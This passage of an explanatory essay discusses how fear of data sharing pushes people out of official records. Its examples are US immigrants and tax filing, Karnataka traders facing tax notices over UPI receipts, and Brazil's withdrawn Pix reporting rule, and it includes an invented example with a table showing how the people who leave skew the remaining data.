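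The best-known figure on taxes is a forecast from the Budget Lab at Yale, which estimated in April 2025 that sharing tax data with immigration officers could cost the government around 300 billion dollars over ten years, as immigrants without legal status stopped filing or moved to jobs paid in cash. The estimate depends on how many people the forecasters assumed would do so. Employers deduct tax from many of these workers' wages, and a worker who stops filing gives up any refund, so the government may lose less than the fall in returns suggests. Counts of returns will also be hard to interpret, because immigrants who have left the country or lost their jobs stop filing too.

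Traders in the Indian state of Karnataka reacted more visibly. In July 2025 the state's tax department sent notices to thousands of small businesses whose receipts through UPI, India's instant payment system, appeared to exceed the limit above which a business must register for sales tax. A vegetable seller in the town of Haveri received a tax demand for 2.9 million rupees on receipts of 16.3 million over four years, although fresh vegetables are exempt. Shops in Bengaluru took down their payment codes and put up signs asking for cash.

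The department could compare a total with a limit without using a trained model. The payment data showed how much money came in, but not what the trader had sold, what she had paid for it or whether some of the money came from relatives. After protests, the chief minister said the state would not pursue past dues from small traders who registered. The signs are good evidence that traders wanted to avoid being recorded, but they don't show how many payments moved to cash.

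On 15 January 2025 Brazil's government withdrew a reporting rule that had taken effect on 1 January. The rule required payment apps and card companies, as well as banks, to tell the tax authority which customers moved more than 5,000 reais a month. It covered Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, which most Brazilians use. The rule created no new tax, but rumours that the government would tax Pix spread quickly, and an opposition politician's video attacking the rule drew hundreds of millions of views.

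There were over 10% fewer Pix payments in early January than in the same days of December. The central bank attributed the drop to the usual lull after Christmas, and comparing two months can't rule that out. In August 2025, after police had accused a criminal organisation of laundering money through payment apps, the tax authority gave the apps the same reporting duties as banks. Fear, much of it about a tax that did not exist, had delayed the reporting rule by about eight months.

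### How fear thins the record

People can withdraw only from records they don't need. A trader can ask for cash, but a family that depends on subsidised rice can't refuse a fingerprint scan. The people who leave are therefore not a random sample, and their absence changes what can be learned from the remaining data.

In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 stallholders who take digital payments earn enough to owe tax. The tax office sends notices based on the payment data, and 300 stallholders go back to cash. They include 60 of the 100 who owe tax, since they have the most to lose, and 240 who owe nothing.

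| | Before the notices | After the notices |
|---|---|---|
| Stallholders the tax office can see | 1,000 | 700 |
| Of those, how many owe tax | 100 | 40 |
| Stallholders with records a lender can use | 1,000 | 700 |

The tax office now finds fewer than half of the people it was looking for. The other 240 have lost the payment history that might have got them a first loan, and a scoring model will give them the same result as people who never had any business. If officials respond by demanding data from more companies, more stallholders may leave.

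Similarly, an immigrant who stops going to a clinic keeps her new address out of the file that immigration officers want, but her doctor can no longer monitor her diabetes. If she later arrives at a hospital in an emergency, the hospital has to treat her at a higher cost, and her address enters the records anyway.

This loop can weaken if people see nothing happen to their neighbours and stop worrying, as Chen and Zhan found with everyday rules in China. A limit on reusing data might also bring people back, but only those who hear of it and believe it. The US Medicaid agency has already reversed one such promise, so a new one, or even a court order, may persuade few immigrants. Rumour can also drive people away when nobody has reused any data, as in Brazil.

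Researchers have particular trouble measuring how many people stay away, because the people most afraid of officials are also the least likely to answer a stranger's questions. If many refuse, a survey will understate the number. Their refusals also leave gaps in the household surveys behind poverty maps and premium formulas.
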